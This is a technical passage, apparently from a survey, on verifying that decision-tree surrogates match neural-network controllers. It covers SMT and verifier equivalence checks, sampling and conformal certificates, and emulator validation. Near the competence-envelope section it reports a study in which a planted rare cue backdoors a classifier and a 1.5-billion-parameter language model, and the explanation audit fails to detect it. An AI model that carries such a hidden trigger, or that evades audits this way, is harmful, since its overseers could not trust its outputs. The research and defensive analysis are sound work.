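For a network with $n$ inputs, hidden layers of widths $w_1,\dots,w_m$ and $k$ actions, the tree has at most

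$$2^k\prod_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{w_j}{i}$$

nodes. One of the test networks drove an underpowered car up a hill, a task called MountainCar, with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three actions. The formula gives a ceiling of about 2.2 million nodes. That is far below the $1.8\times10^{19}$ on-off combinations of 64 units, most of which no input can produce. A network that balances a pole on a cart, with four inputs and two layers of eight units, has a ceiling of about 106,000. Actual trees can be much smaller, and Chang and colleagues converted every controller they tried in under 60 seconds.

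The upper bound grows as a power of the layer width, but the exponent depends on both the number of inputs and the number of layers. With 16 inputs and two layers of 64 units, the product of sums alone is about $5\times10^{29}$.

A tree anywhere near these upper bounds would be too large for anyone to read, and every test in it may be a weighted sum of all the inputs. With only two inputs, the leaves can still be drawn as areas on a plane. Chang and colleagues did this for MountainCar, and the areas became more intricate as they added layers. They keep the network in control and use the tree to prove how the controlled system behaves, not as an explanation. These proofs ran up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for the pole.

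An exact tree can still help to certify a readable one. Each leaf of the exact tree is a set of states in which the network's action is known, so comparing a small surrogate with those leaves would identify every state where the surrogate and the network disagree.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

Another method leaves the network unchanged and searches for a state where the surrogate acts differently. If the region contains a modest number of separate states, running both policies in each one and finding the same action every time proves that they agree. With continuous variables, the search needs a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist.

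Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, set out several criteria for calling two networks equivalent. Three of them matter here:

- *Strict equivalence*: the outputs are identical for every input.
- *Equivalence within a tolerance*: the outputs never differ by $\varepsilon$ or more.
- *Same top action*: the highest output is always the same one.

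*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) states the last two criteria for a chosen set of inputs, which is the form a certificate needs. These criteria are agreement within a tolerance, which suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, and agreement on the top action, which suits discrete actions because a tree usually outputs nothing else. Neither criterion implies the other. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are within 0.02 of scores of 0.49 and 0.51 but lead to a different action.

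To check for the same top action in a region $R$, the solver looks for a state $s$ that satisfies

$$s\in R,\qquad y=f(s),\qquad \hat\pi(s)=a,\qquad y_b>y_a\ \text{ for some } b\neq a,$$

where $f$ gives the network's scores. Each hidden unit becomes an either-or constraint: either $z\ge 0$ and $h=z$, or $z<0$ and $h=0$. The tree becomes a list of inequalities for each leaf. If a solution exists, it is a concrete state in which the policies disagree (exact ties need a convention). If the solver proves that there is none, the policies agree throughout $R$.

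Eleftheriadis and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

$$z_1=-2x_1+x_2+1,\qquad z_2=x_1+2x_2+1,$$
$$y_1=2h_1-h_2+2,\qquad y_2=-h_1-2h_2+2 .$$

Suppose the surrogate is a one-leaf tree that always chooses action 1. It disagrees with the network only where $y_2>y_1$. On this square, $h_1$ is at least 0 and $h_2$ is at least 1, so $y_1-y_2=3h_1+h_2$ is at least 1. The tree therefore chooses the same action as the network, which has 12 weights and biases, everywhere on the square.

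General-purpose solvers run out of time on much larger networks. Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave the solver Z3 ten minutes per question on a laptop. Z3 took 182 seconds to prove that two networks, with 457 and 437 parameters, always had the same top output. They then compared a 7,960-parameter network for recognising handwritten digits with copies in which they had changed some weights. With one changed weight, Z3 proved equivalence within a tolerance in 30 seconds but could not determine whether the top outputs always matched. With two changed weights, it could not answer either question.

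Finding a disagreement is usually easier than ruling one out. The same researchers used Z3 to compare three versions of a lane-keeping controller trained for slightly different lengths of time. Z3 took about two seconds to show that their outputs were not identical, but it could not determine within ten minutes whether the steering outputs, which range from −1.04 to 1.04, ever differed by more than 0.5.

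Better software helps, but Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that checking two ReLU networks for the same top output is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They also consider proving that the outputs match "typically impossible" over large parts of the input space when one network is a pruned copy of the other, because removing weights always changes some decisions. A small tree will usually differ from its network more than a pruned copy does. An attempt to certify a whole region is therefore likely to fail because the tree and the network choose different actions somewhere in it, even if the solver is fast enough.

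### One query per leaf

Breaking the region up makes partial success possible. A tree that tests one variable at a time assigns a box to each leaf, with a range for every variable, and chooses a single action $a$ throughout that box. The tree agrees with the network everywhere if, for every leaf, the network also prefers $a$ on the whole box $B$:

$$\min_{s\in B}\,\bigl[f_a(s)-f_b(s)\bigr]>0\quad\text{for every other action } b .$$

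The query no longer contains the tree. Specialists in image recognition ask the same question when they check whether small changes to the pixels could alter a label, so their tools, called neural network verifiers, apply directly.

These tools typically compute a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before, which avoids examining every combination of active units. In the two-unit network above, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 1 and 4, so $y_1$ lies between −2 and 5 and $y_2$ between −8 and 0. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out $y_2$ exceeding $y_1$. Bounding the difference $y_1-y_2=3h_1+h_2$ directly gives a range from 1 to 10, which proves that $y_1$ is always larger. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, either by cutting the box in two or by treating a unit's on and off cases separately, and computes new bounds for each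 part. This is called *branch and bound*, and the number of parts can double with each round.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), a query ends when the verifier proves that the decision is constant, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Applying such queries to a surrogate tree would sort its leaves into proved, refuted and undecided. A reader could rely fully on the proved leaves even if the rest of the tree were poor. Sampling within the undecided leaves could provide weaker evidence about them.

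Many leaves will fail, because the edges of their boxes rarely line up with the network's decision boundaries. For example, a leaf in a surrogate for the toy Pong controller might move the paddle up when the ball is between 10 and 12 and the paddle is between 8 and 10. The controller keeps the paddle still when the gap is at most 1, which happens in one eighth of the box by area. A yes-or-no query therefore refutes the leaf, even though it matches the controller in the other seven eighths.

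*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a program that could recover the part of the leaf where the surrogate and network agree. It searches a box for areas in which the network provably gives a stated output, and describes them by linear inequalities. Here it could certify an area approaching seven eighths of the leaf. The guarantee covers every state in that area, but the program estimates the area's share of the box by random sampling. PREMAP2 ran at least ten times faster than its predecessor on reinforcement-learning control tasks.

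Teuber and colleagues instead relax the criterion, requiring the same top output only where the original network assigns its choice a probability of at least $\delta$. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the top score there exceeds every other score by at least $\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$, or about 2.2 for $\delta=0.9$. Near a decision boundary the top two scores are close, so the criterion allows the staircase errors that a readable tree can hardly avoid there. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, their tool proved 77 such claims, while a leading general verifier proved 18.

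The weaker criterion can leave most of a leaf without a guarantee. If the toy controller's scores went through softmax, it would reach 90% confidence only where the gap exceeded about 3.5. The example leaf would pass, but the guarantee would cover only 3% of it. The criterion also relies on the network's confidence, which can be high even in a state unlike any it trained on.

### What verifiers can handle

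Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on the annual competition for these tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, which covers seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The smallest networks have a few hundred parameters. One benchmark, on aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs and 13,000 parameters, and another uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

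The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a leaf query is feasible, because the size of the box matters too. Some queries about the 138-million-parameter classifier let only a single pixel of one image vary. Those about two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, let each pixel change by at most 1/255. Tree leaves are often much larger. A path through a tree of depth 15 tests at most 15 features, so if the tree uses 50, at least 35 keep their full range in every leaf.

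Equivalence proofs are most promising for controllers with few inputs. In tests on collision-avoidance networks and pruned copies of them, Teuber and colleagues proved equivalence within a tolerance for 150 queries and found counterexamples for 153, compared with 121 and 150 for α,β-CROWN. De Palma and colleagues found that verifying networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units often reaches the time limit, and that even finding one counterexample can become infeasible.

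The competition also includes LinearizeNN, a benchmark that comes very close to certifying a surrogate. A network with about 203,000 parameters steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and linear formulas approximate the network, each in its own region. For each region, the verifier must decide whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula, which is a leaf query with a tolerance.

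The benchmark also avoids describing a region in pixels. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a region is a range for each. The same approach could cover Pong with a motionless opponent, since a generator could draw the screen for any arrangement of ball and paddles. The certificate would then depend on the generated images resembling the real ones closely enough for the controller to treat them alike.

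Not every positive answer from these tools is a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and local optimisation, and Kaulen and colleagues describe its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding also matters because computers don't run networks in exact arithmetic. The developers of PyRAT, the third-placed tool, state that its results account for rounding. A certificate should therefore name the tool and mode that produced it.

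Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, which can also encode ReLU networks, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and hardware. Solvers will probably keep getting faster and settle more of the undecided leaves, but they can't prove agreement on a leaf where the tree and the network choose different actions.

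### Proving something about the tree alone

Much of the work that combines distillation with formal proof verifies that the tree has some desirable property, such as never losing a game, without comparing the tree to the network. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER ("verifiability via iterative policy extraction") for such proofs.

The main example from Bastani and colleagues is a simplified Pong with a wall, where the state consists of five numbers: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. A tree never loses if a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again. They wrote the rules of the game and the tree's tests as linear constraints and used Z3 to search for a starting state from which the ball does not return in time.

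This search exposed the 31-node tree's fault near the edge of the screen, and the researchers tried two repairs. In one, they added a top node that chooses a safer action in the problem states. In the other, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. In both cases, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

Neither proof is about the network. The first concerns a tree that the researchers edited by hand for safety. They do not report whether the network takes the same action in the states affected by the edit. The second concerns a version of the game with a longer paddle. Bastani and colleagues write that they "have no way of knowing" whether the network has faults of its own.

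In their pole-balancing experiments, the researchers wanted to prove that the controlled pole settles into the upright position. Neither the network nor the tree distilled from it had this property, since both only kept the pole from falling. So the researchers distilled a new tree from a different controller, based on classical control theory, and proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the upright position. This is a sensible way to obtain a safe controller, but the new tree does not explain the network.

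A proof about the tree would also hold for the network if a second proof showed that both take the same action in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starting states, because they would then follow identical paths. The toy Pong tree has 16 leaves, so the second proof would take 16 queries, one per leaf, each in five variables. That may not have been feasible in 2018. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Atari Pong could change before the action did, which took just under 2.9 seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a seven-input network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Bastani and colleagues had trained that network separately, so the comparison is about speed, not fidelity.

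### Verifying a team of drones through its trees

Farooq and Iqbal tried to use simulation to make trees match networks more closely. Their simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange coded messages and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. For a team of five, they recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted a tree of depth 15 for each drone. Trees that used the raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of held-out cases. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%.

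Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, so nobody will read it in full. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. They report no separate agreement rate for those subtrees, which are the part a person would use as an explanation.

They then translated the trees for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with finitely many states. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability based on the leaf's purity on held-out data, which averaged 94%, and otherwise picks another action at random. A model of the full team would be too large, so this one follows two drones at a time and represents the others by statistics from 1,000 further episodes. Adding up the collision probabilities for all pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability, provided that the figure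 for each pair is right.

The model satisfied 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed the requirement to capture all targets in at least half the episodes and one on dividing roles among the drones. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Requirement | Model built from the trees | Original networks |
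|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

Both columns give the same verdict on every requirement, and their safety figures are close. This is useful evidence about the networks, although it comes from simulation, and it is far more informative than the horizon bound, which rules out nothing here. Anyone who wants only the networks' collision rate could take it from the last column without fitting a tree.

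The networks do slightly better on all six properties, and each difference exceeds its stated margin of error. The random actions added at the leaves explain part of the difference. Without them, the model's figure for leaving the permitted area falls from 2.1% to 1.9%, and its figure for separation rises from 97.2% to 97.6%, which closes about two thirds of each gap. The random actions explain little of the 4.4-point gap in capturing all targets, since removing them changes such results by less than 0.3 points.

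Farooq and Iqbal also looked at where the trees and networks disagreed. About 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. They think this explains why the safety figures match better than the teamwork figures. This is plausible, but it depends on how common each situation is. The 7% amounts to about 0.15% of all states. If drones are that close together in 1% of states, the trees disagree with the networks in about 15% of those states, seven times the overall rate.

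They don't claim that their bounds are provably conservative, and one of their calculations suggests why. They estimate that errors in modelling the other drones could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability of a seven-drone team, and write that the total would stay well below the 1% limit. But the model's estimate for that team is already 0.41%, so the total could reach 2.09%, which is over the limit. The same calculation for a five-drone team gives 1.1%, which is also over.

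All of these results assume that the drones start in random positions spread evenly over the grid. Farooq and Iqbal state that starts that are clustered, near the boundary or chosen by an adversary "are not covered" and could give different safety results. They suggest running PRISM again with other starting positions, which requires no new trees. That would show how the existing trees behave from a clustered start, but not whether the networks behave the same way. A clustered start also puts the drones in crowded areas from the first step, where most of the known disagreements occur.

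## Statistical guarantees from random samples

A tester can draw states at random, run both policies on each one and count the disagreements. This requires no solver and works for networks of any size. But the resulting guarantee always allows some disagreement and applies only to the distribution the states were drawn from.

### The zero-disagreement test

If the surrogate and the network disagree at a rate $p$, then $n$ independent draws show no disagreement with probability $(1-p)^n$. Once that probability is at most 5%, a clean sample lets the tester claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$. The condition is

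$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n \ge \frac{3}{p}.$$

Certifying a disagreement rate of 1% takes 299 draws if no disagreements are allowed. Certifying 0.005%, the rate that the horizon bound required for the drone trees, takes about 60,000. A test can also allow a few disagreements if the tester fixes the number in advance. Certifying the 1% rate then takes 473 draws with one disagreement allowed, or 628 with two.

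A surrogate's true disagreement rate must be well below the certified rate for it to have a good chance of passing. With 299 draws, a true rate of about 0.23% gives an even chance. The drone trees, at 2.1%, would pass about once in 570 attempts.

### Whole episodes as draws

The calculation assumes independent draws, but successive states of an episode are far from independent. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network throughout one episode in 20 and never in the others, so its disagreement rate is 5%. Two episodes of 200 steps contain 400 states, more than the 299 the formula requires, yet they show no disagreement 90% of the time.

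Taking one random state from each episode solves this problem but discards most of the data. Treating the whole episode as a single draw is cleaner. The tester lets the network play and checks at every step whether the surrogate would have chosen the same action. If 299 independent episodes contain no disagreement, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of episodes contain any. As in the horizon bound, the probability of a crash, or of any other event, then differs between the two policies by at most one percentage point.

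For 200-step episodes, this test uses 59,800 states, almost as many as the 60,000 that the horizon bound requires for the same conclusion. But those 60,000 states must be independent, so each would have to come from a separate episode. The episodes must also vary independently. If a deterministic network plays a deterministic game from a fixed starting position, all 299 episodes will be identical.

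Few readable surrogates could pass such a test, because even the drone trees probably disagree with their networks in most episodes. A more practical test measures how far apart the two policies are in each episode and puts a limit on that distance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a limit on the next one. For a controller that outputs a steering angle, it could work like this:

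1. Fit the surrogate and make no further changes to it.
2. Run 99 new episodes and record one error from each, such as the largest gap between the two policies' steering angles.
3. Sort the 99 errors and call the 95th smallest $d$.
4. Predict that the error in the next episode will be at most $d$, with a probability of at least 95%.

The method assumes that the 100 episodes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, for $n$ errors and a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the rank to use is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The errors can follow any distribution, and the surrogate can be of any kind. If the actions are discrete, the error could be the share of steps on which the policies disagree.

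The 95% is an average over all the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. Any one sample gives a value of $d$ that is a little too large or too small. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that with many calibration errors, the true coverage falls below the target for about half of all samples. With 99 errors, it falls below 95% for about 44% of samples and below 90% for about 2.5%.

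A certificate needs a confidence level for the particular error bound $d$ it reports, and setting $d$ to a higher-ranked error provides one. With 99 sampled errors, using the 98th smallest instead of the 95th gives about 96% confidence that the true coverage is at least 95%. Using the largest of 299 errors gives 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 99%. This last case is the zero-disagreement test with "an error above $d$" in place of "a disagreement".

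### Probabilistic surrogates

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, applied this method to simulated vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Their surrogates don't choose actions. They take the settings $\theta$ of a simulated run, such as a car's starting position and speed, and predict one number about the whole run, such as the margin by which it meets a safety requirement. If $\gamma(\theta)$ is the true number and $\hat\mu(\theta)$ the prediction, then $\hat\mu$ is a *$(\delta,\epsilon)$-probabilistic surrogate* when

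$$\Pr_{\theta\sim D}\bigl[\,|\gamma(\theta)-\hat\mu(\theta)|\le\delta\,\bigr]\ge 1-\epsilon .$$

A statistical guarantee relaxes the strict requirement that the surrogate's error never exceed $\delta$ for any setting. Fan and colleagues fit the surrogate to half of the simulations and obtain $\delta$ from the other half by conformal prediction. If the lowest prediction in a region, minus $\delta$, is above zero, they label the region safe. If the result is inconclusive, they split the region and repeat the procedure with new simulations in each part.

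In the MountainCar test, the starting position and speed varied, and the car had to reach the goal within ten seconds. With 100 simulations per region and a 95% level, the procedure divided the settings into 364 regions and labelled 88.7% of the area safe and 11.3% unsafe. Although the problem has only two variables, the final regions alone required 36,400 simulations. A safe label still allows up to 5% of the runs in that region to fail.

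A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration errors, although Fan and colleagues write that the method can potentially give the required guarantee with any number of samples. For their blood sugar control experiments, they list 10 simulations per region, which leaves five for calibration. At the 95% level, their formula uses the sixth smallest error, but there are only five, so it gives no finite limit.

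Splitting suits decision trees because the leaves already divide the states into regions. A tester could draw 299 states from each leaf and certify each leaf separately. A 16-leaf tree would need 574 draws per leaf for all its guarantees to hold together with 95% confidence. The certificate would have to state how the tester drew states within a leaf, since the 1% bound refers to that distribution.

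In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2022) ran LAV, a self-driving system, in a traffic simulator and fitted a surrogate that predicts the smallest distance between the car and other road users during a run. They wanted 99.9% confidence that the surrogate's error stays within a limit in at least 99% of runs, which requires 1,582 random runs by their formula.

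In two of the scenarios, the limit was above 12, on a scale where a distance of 0.1 metres counts as safe. The cause was a fault in LAV, which sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. Li and colleagues found 1 such run in one scenario and 26 in the other, out of 3,000. They discarded these runs and retrained the surrogates, and the limits fell to 0.71 and 2.67. These smaller limits apply only to runs in which LAV doesn't stop this way. If the 3,000 runs were all from the second scenario, the fault occurs in 0.87% of them, which is most of the 1% that the guarantee allows.

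### Intervals for emulators

Engineers have tested conformal prediction extensively on emulators of physical simulators. Many emulators are Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation defines an interval around the prediction, but the interval contains the simulator's output at the stated rate only if the model's assumptions hold.

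Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, tested such intervals on a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. They had 1,000 simulations and used 800 for fitting. To avoid setting any aside for calibration, they refitted the emulator once for each simulation, leaving that simulation out, and recorded the error on it. They scaled each error by a power of the emulator's own standard deviation, so the intervals are wider where the emulator is less certain. The most accurate of their emulators explained 99.7% of the variance, yet its own intervals were too narrow:

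| Target coverage | Emulator's own intervals | Conformal intervals | Increase in average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 12% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 37% |

High accuracy therefore did not ensure a good estimate of the remaining error, but a modest widening fixed most of the problem. The conformal column comes from the more cautious of two versions, which guarantees the target coverage, while the other guarantees only 90% when the target is 95%.

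Neural emulators can be much more overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reports that intervals from one neural emulator of waves covered 4.5% of the true values, against a target of 90%. Conformal calibration raised this to 90.3%. Across problems ranging from simple equations to global weather, coverage after calibration was between 89.2% and 94.9%.

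Gopakumar and colleagues tested some of these emulators on physics absent from their training data, such as waves travelling at half the original speed. The intervals kept their coverage because the calibration data also came from the slower waves. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds however much the training data differ from the calibration data, but a poor emulator gets wider intervals. For a model of plasma density, the intervals were about four times as wide before the model had trained on any plasma data as after fine-tuning, with coverage close to 90% in both cases.

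Coverage can fall below its target when the data in use differ from the calibration data. Gopakumar and colleagues also worked with an emulator that predicts the next ten camera frames of the plasma inside MAST, an experimental fusion reactor. After calibration, its intervals covered 91.3% of the true values, against a target of 90%. When they applied the same intervals to a plasma discharge with a different profile, coverage fell short of the target.

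A surrogate policy calibrated on ordinary episodes and used after a sensor breaks has the same problem as the emulator on the dissimilar discharge. If the tester can simulate the broken sensor, recalibrating on those simulated episodes solves the problem, as new calibration data did for the slower waves.

### Known and bounded shifts

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, is designed for cases where a tester knows how the conditions will change but cannot draw calibration data from the new ones. It weights each calibration error by the density ratio $D'(s)/D(s)$, the same ratio that limits how much a disagreement rate can grow, and gives the new state its own weight. The method then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the first one at which the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total.

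In the earlier drone example, near-wall states rise from 1% of the total to 30%, so each has a weight of 30 and every other state has a weight of about 0.7. A sample of 99 calibration states contains about one near-wall state and has a total weight of about 99. If the new state is also near a wall, it adds another 30. The calibration errors then make up only 77% of the weight, so the method gives no finite limit. A finite limit for near-wall states requires about 570 calibration states, including five or six near a wall.

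The method also requires overlapping support, meaning every kind of state in the new distribution has some probability under the old one. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes how coverage can fail badly when the ratio is unbounded or has to be estimated, because a few examples with huge weights determine the limit. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage. Estimating the ratio is especially hard when a state has many variables, as Gopakumar and colleagues also note.

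A tester who cannot specify the new distribution may still be able to bound its distance from the old one. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a coverage guarantee that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the old one. In one special case, the distance is total variation. If it is at most 0.03, a limit with 98% coverage under the old distribution has at least 95% under the new one. In the drone example the distance is 0.29, so even full coverage before the shift would guarantee only 71% after it.

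*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers a family of density ratios at once. The family could include every possible mix of near-wall, crowded and open-space states, so the operator wouldn't have to know which mix will occur. The sample must still contain enough states of each kind.

Other methods estimate the loss of coverage from how much the distribution of errors shifts. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2% on six datasets, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those from a worst-case method. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss using new inputs whose correct answers are unknown. A tester who can query the network on the new states can get those answers directly, and so has little use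 for such a bound.

### The competence envelope

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposes certifying a model's explanations separately from its predictions. It defines a *competence envelope* as the set of operating conditions in which both certificates hold. The prediction certificate requires conformal coverage of at least 88%, with a target of 90%. The explanation certificate compares a profile of how strongly the model depends on each input with a reference profile, and requires the cosine distance $S$ between them to be at most 0.20.

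They base their argument for two certificates on a pair of models that are identical except that one gives a large weight to an input that is always zero in the certification data. The models make the same predictions on all of that data, so no statistic computed from those predictions can distinguish them. When the researchers activated the input in a simulation, accuracy was 82% for the first model and 41% for the second.

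They then trained classifiers to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages would be widely forwarded, and each certificate detected a problem that the other missed. Coverage fell from 93% to 82% between the January and May messages, while the profile barely changed. When they cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, $S$ rose from 0.13 to 0.33, but coverage stayed at about 91%.

The evidence on deliberate tampering is weaker. The researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages, and adding it to other messages then fooled the classifier 88% of the time, up from 28%. Coverage stayed at 90%. $S$ rose with the strength of the attack, but only from 0.10 to 0.18, so the explanation certificate would still have passed at its limit of 0.20. In a similar test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The explanation audit did not detect it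 because it used only texts without the cue.

The quantity $1-S$, which Shakhovska and colleagues call fidelity, measures whether a model still relies on its inputs as it did before, not whether a surrogate chooses the same actions as the policy. Their theorem also applies to surrogates, where it means that a tree has the same agreement rate on the sample with two networks that differ only in states outside it.

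They conclude that finding such a difference before deployment requires access to the model's internals. This follows only if the tester is limited to data from the certification distribution. A tester who can query the model on constructed inputs could set the silent input to one and see the predictions change, although the tester would first have to suspect that input. They also state that "no such certificate can hold" when the shift is unbounded, and recommend that the system then decline to answer.

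### Evidence from the network itself

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (August 2026) study searches for new materials, catalysts and similar designs, in which a surrogate predicts the outcome of expensive experiments. They prove that researchers can use the surrogate without restriction to choose what to try next, as long as every certified conclusion rests on real experiments. A bad surrogate then wastes experiments, but the probability of a wrong certificate stays within the stated limit.

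The guarantee fails if predictions count as measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a search with two candidates in which the surrogate's predictions confirm one another, and the procedure certifies the worse candidate every time without running any experiments. They still allow predictions calibrated with real measurements, including conformal prediction.

Testers measure a surrogate policy's agreement with the network by querying the network. If a tester working only from recorded episodes fills in the network's missing actions with the surrogate's predictions, agreement on those states will be perfect because the test compares the surrogate with itself.

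Ma and Zhao also show that a random audit can greatly understate errors when people use the surrogate to select cases. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates 1% of candidates, and a search picks the highest-rated of 100. The pool will contain at least one overrated candidate 63% of the time, and the search will then probably pick one. Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the selection process itself, by repeating it and checking only the winners. Showing that fewer than 1% of searches pick an overrated candidate would take 299 evaluations this way, compared with about 30,000 in a random audit.

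People who read a policy tree also select which branches to examine, for instance only the branches of a drone's tree that lead to likely collisions. A tester should select branches the same way and compare the tree with the network on the states that reach them.

The same problem arises in choosing a tree. If a researcher tests 20 trees that each disagree with the network 1% of the time, using 299 new draws for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, so the chosen tree needs a fresh test. Ma and Zhao add that an audit expires when the model is retrained or conditions drift, so a certificate for a network that is still learning soon lapses.

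### States unlike any in the sample

A test that finds no disagreements limits how often they occur under the sampling distribution, but it does not establish agreement in any particular state. A test of 299 episodes has about a 74% chance of missing a situation that arises in one episode in 1,000. The surrogate could be wrong every time that situation arises and still satisfy a certificate that allows disagreement in 1% of episodes. If the situation never arises under the sampling distribution, drawing more episodes from that distribution will not test it.

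A guarantee for each state, called *conditional coverage*, would solve this problem. Fan and colleagues describe it as much stronger than average coverage and hard to achieve without assumptions about the data. With continuous variables, a sample almost never contains the exact state being certified, so the evidence has to come from nearby states, which again requires a smoothness assumption.

The width of a conformal interval may not show that a state is unfamiliar either. The basic method applies the same limit $d$ to every state, however unusual. Scaling by an emulator's standard deviation, as Jaber and colleagues do, can widen the interval for unfamiliar inputs. But the amount of widening depends on the emulator's assumptions, and the calibration errors cannot confirm that amount for inputs unlike any in the sample.

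## Validation methods borrowed from simulator emulation

Statisticians who work with slow simulators have developed methods for testing an emulator's assumptions, and a tester could apply them to a surrogate policy. These methods check whether a model's uncertainty estimates are accurate across a whole region, including parts that ordinary runs seldom reach.

### How a Gaussian-process emulator works

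A Gaussian process treats the simulator's output as an unknown function and gives its values at any set of inputs a joint normal distribution. The statistician begins with two choices. The *prior mean* $m(x)$ is a first guess at the output for input $x$, often a straight-line trend. The *covariance* describes how far the output may stray from that guess and how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is

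$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,x')=\sigma^2 C(x,x'),\qquad C(x,x')=\exp\Bigl[-\sum_k\Bigl(\frac{x_k-x'_k}{\psi_k}\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance, and $\psi_k$ is the *correlation length* of input $k$. A short correlation length means the output can change quickly as that input changes.

The statistician then runs the simulator at $n$ chosen inputs and conditions the normal distribution on the outputs $\mathbf{y}$. This gives a new mean and variance at every input:

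$$m^*(x)=m(x)+t(x)^\top A^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}),\qquad v^*(x)=\sigma^2\bigl[1-t(x)^\top A^{-1}t(x)\bigr].$$

The vector $\mathbf{m}$ holds the prior means at the $n$ inputs, $A$ holds the correlations between the runs, and $t(x)$ holds the correlations between $x$ and each run.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance and correlation length are both 1, and a single simulator run at $x=0$ returns 2. At $x=0.5$ the correlation with that run is 0.78, so the prediction is 1.56 with a standard deviation of 0.63. At $x=2$ the correlation is only 0.02, so the prediction is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.9998, almost exactly its value before the run.

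In practice the statistician has to estimate the trend, the variance and the correlation lengths from the same runs. The usual method allows for uncertainty in the trend and the variance, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, but treats the estimated correlation lengths as exact.

### Testing the stated uncertainty

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, proposed a set of checks that compare the emulator with new simulator runs, called validation points. The training runs can't serve this purpose because the emulator reproduces them exactly. The simplest check divides each error by the standard deviation that the emulator gave for it:

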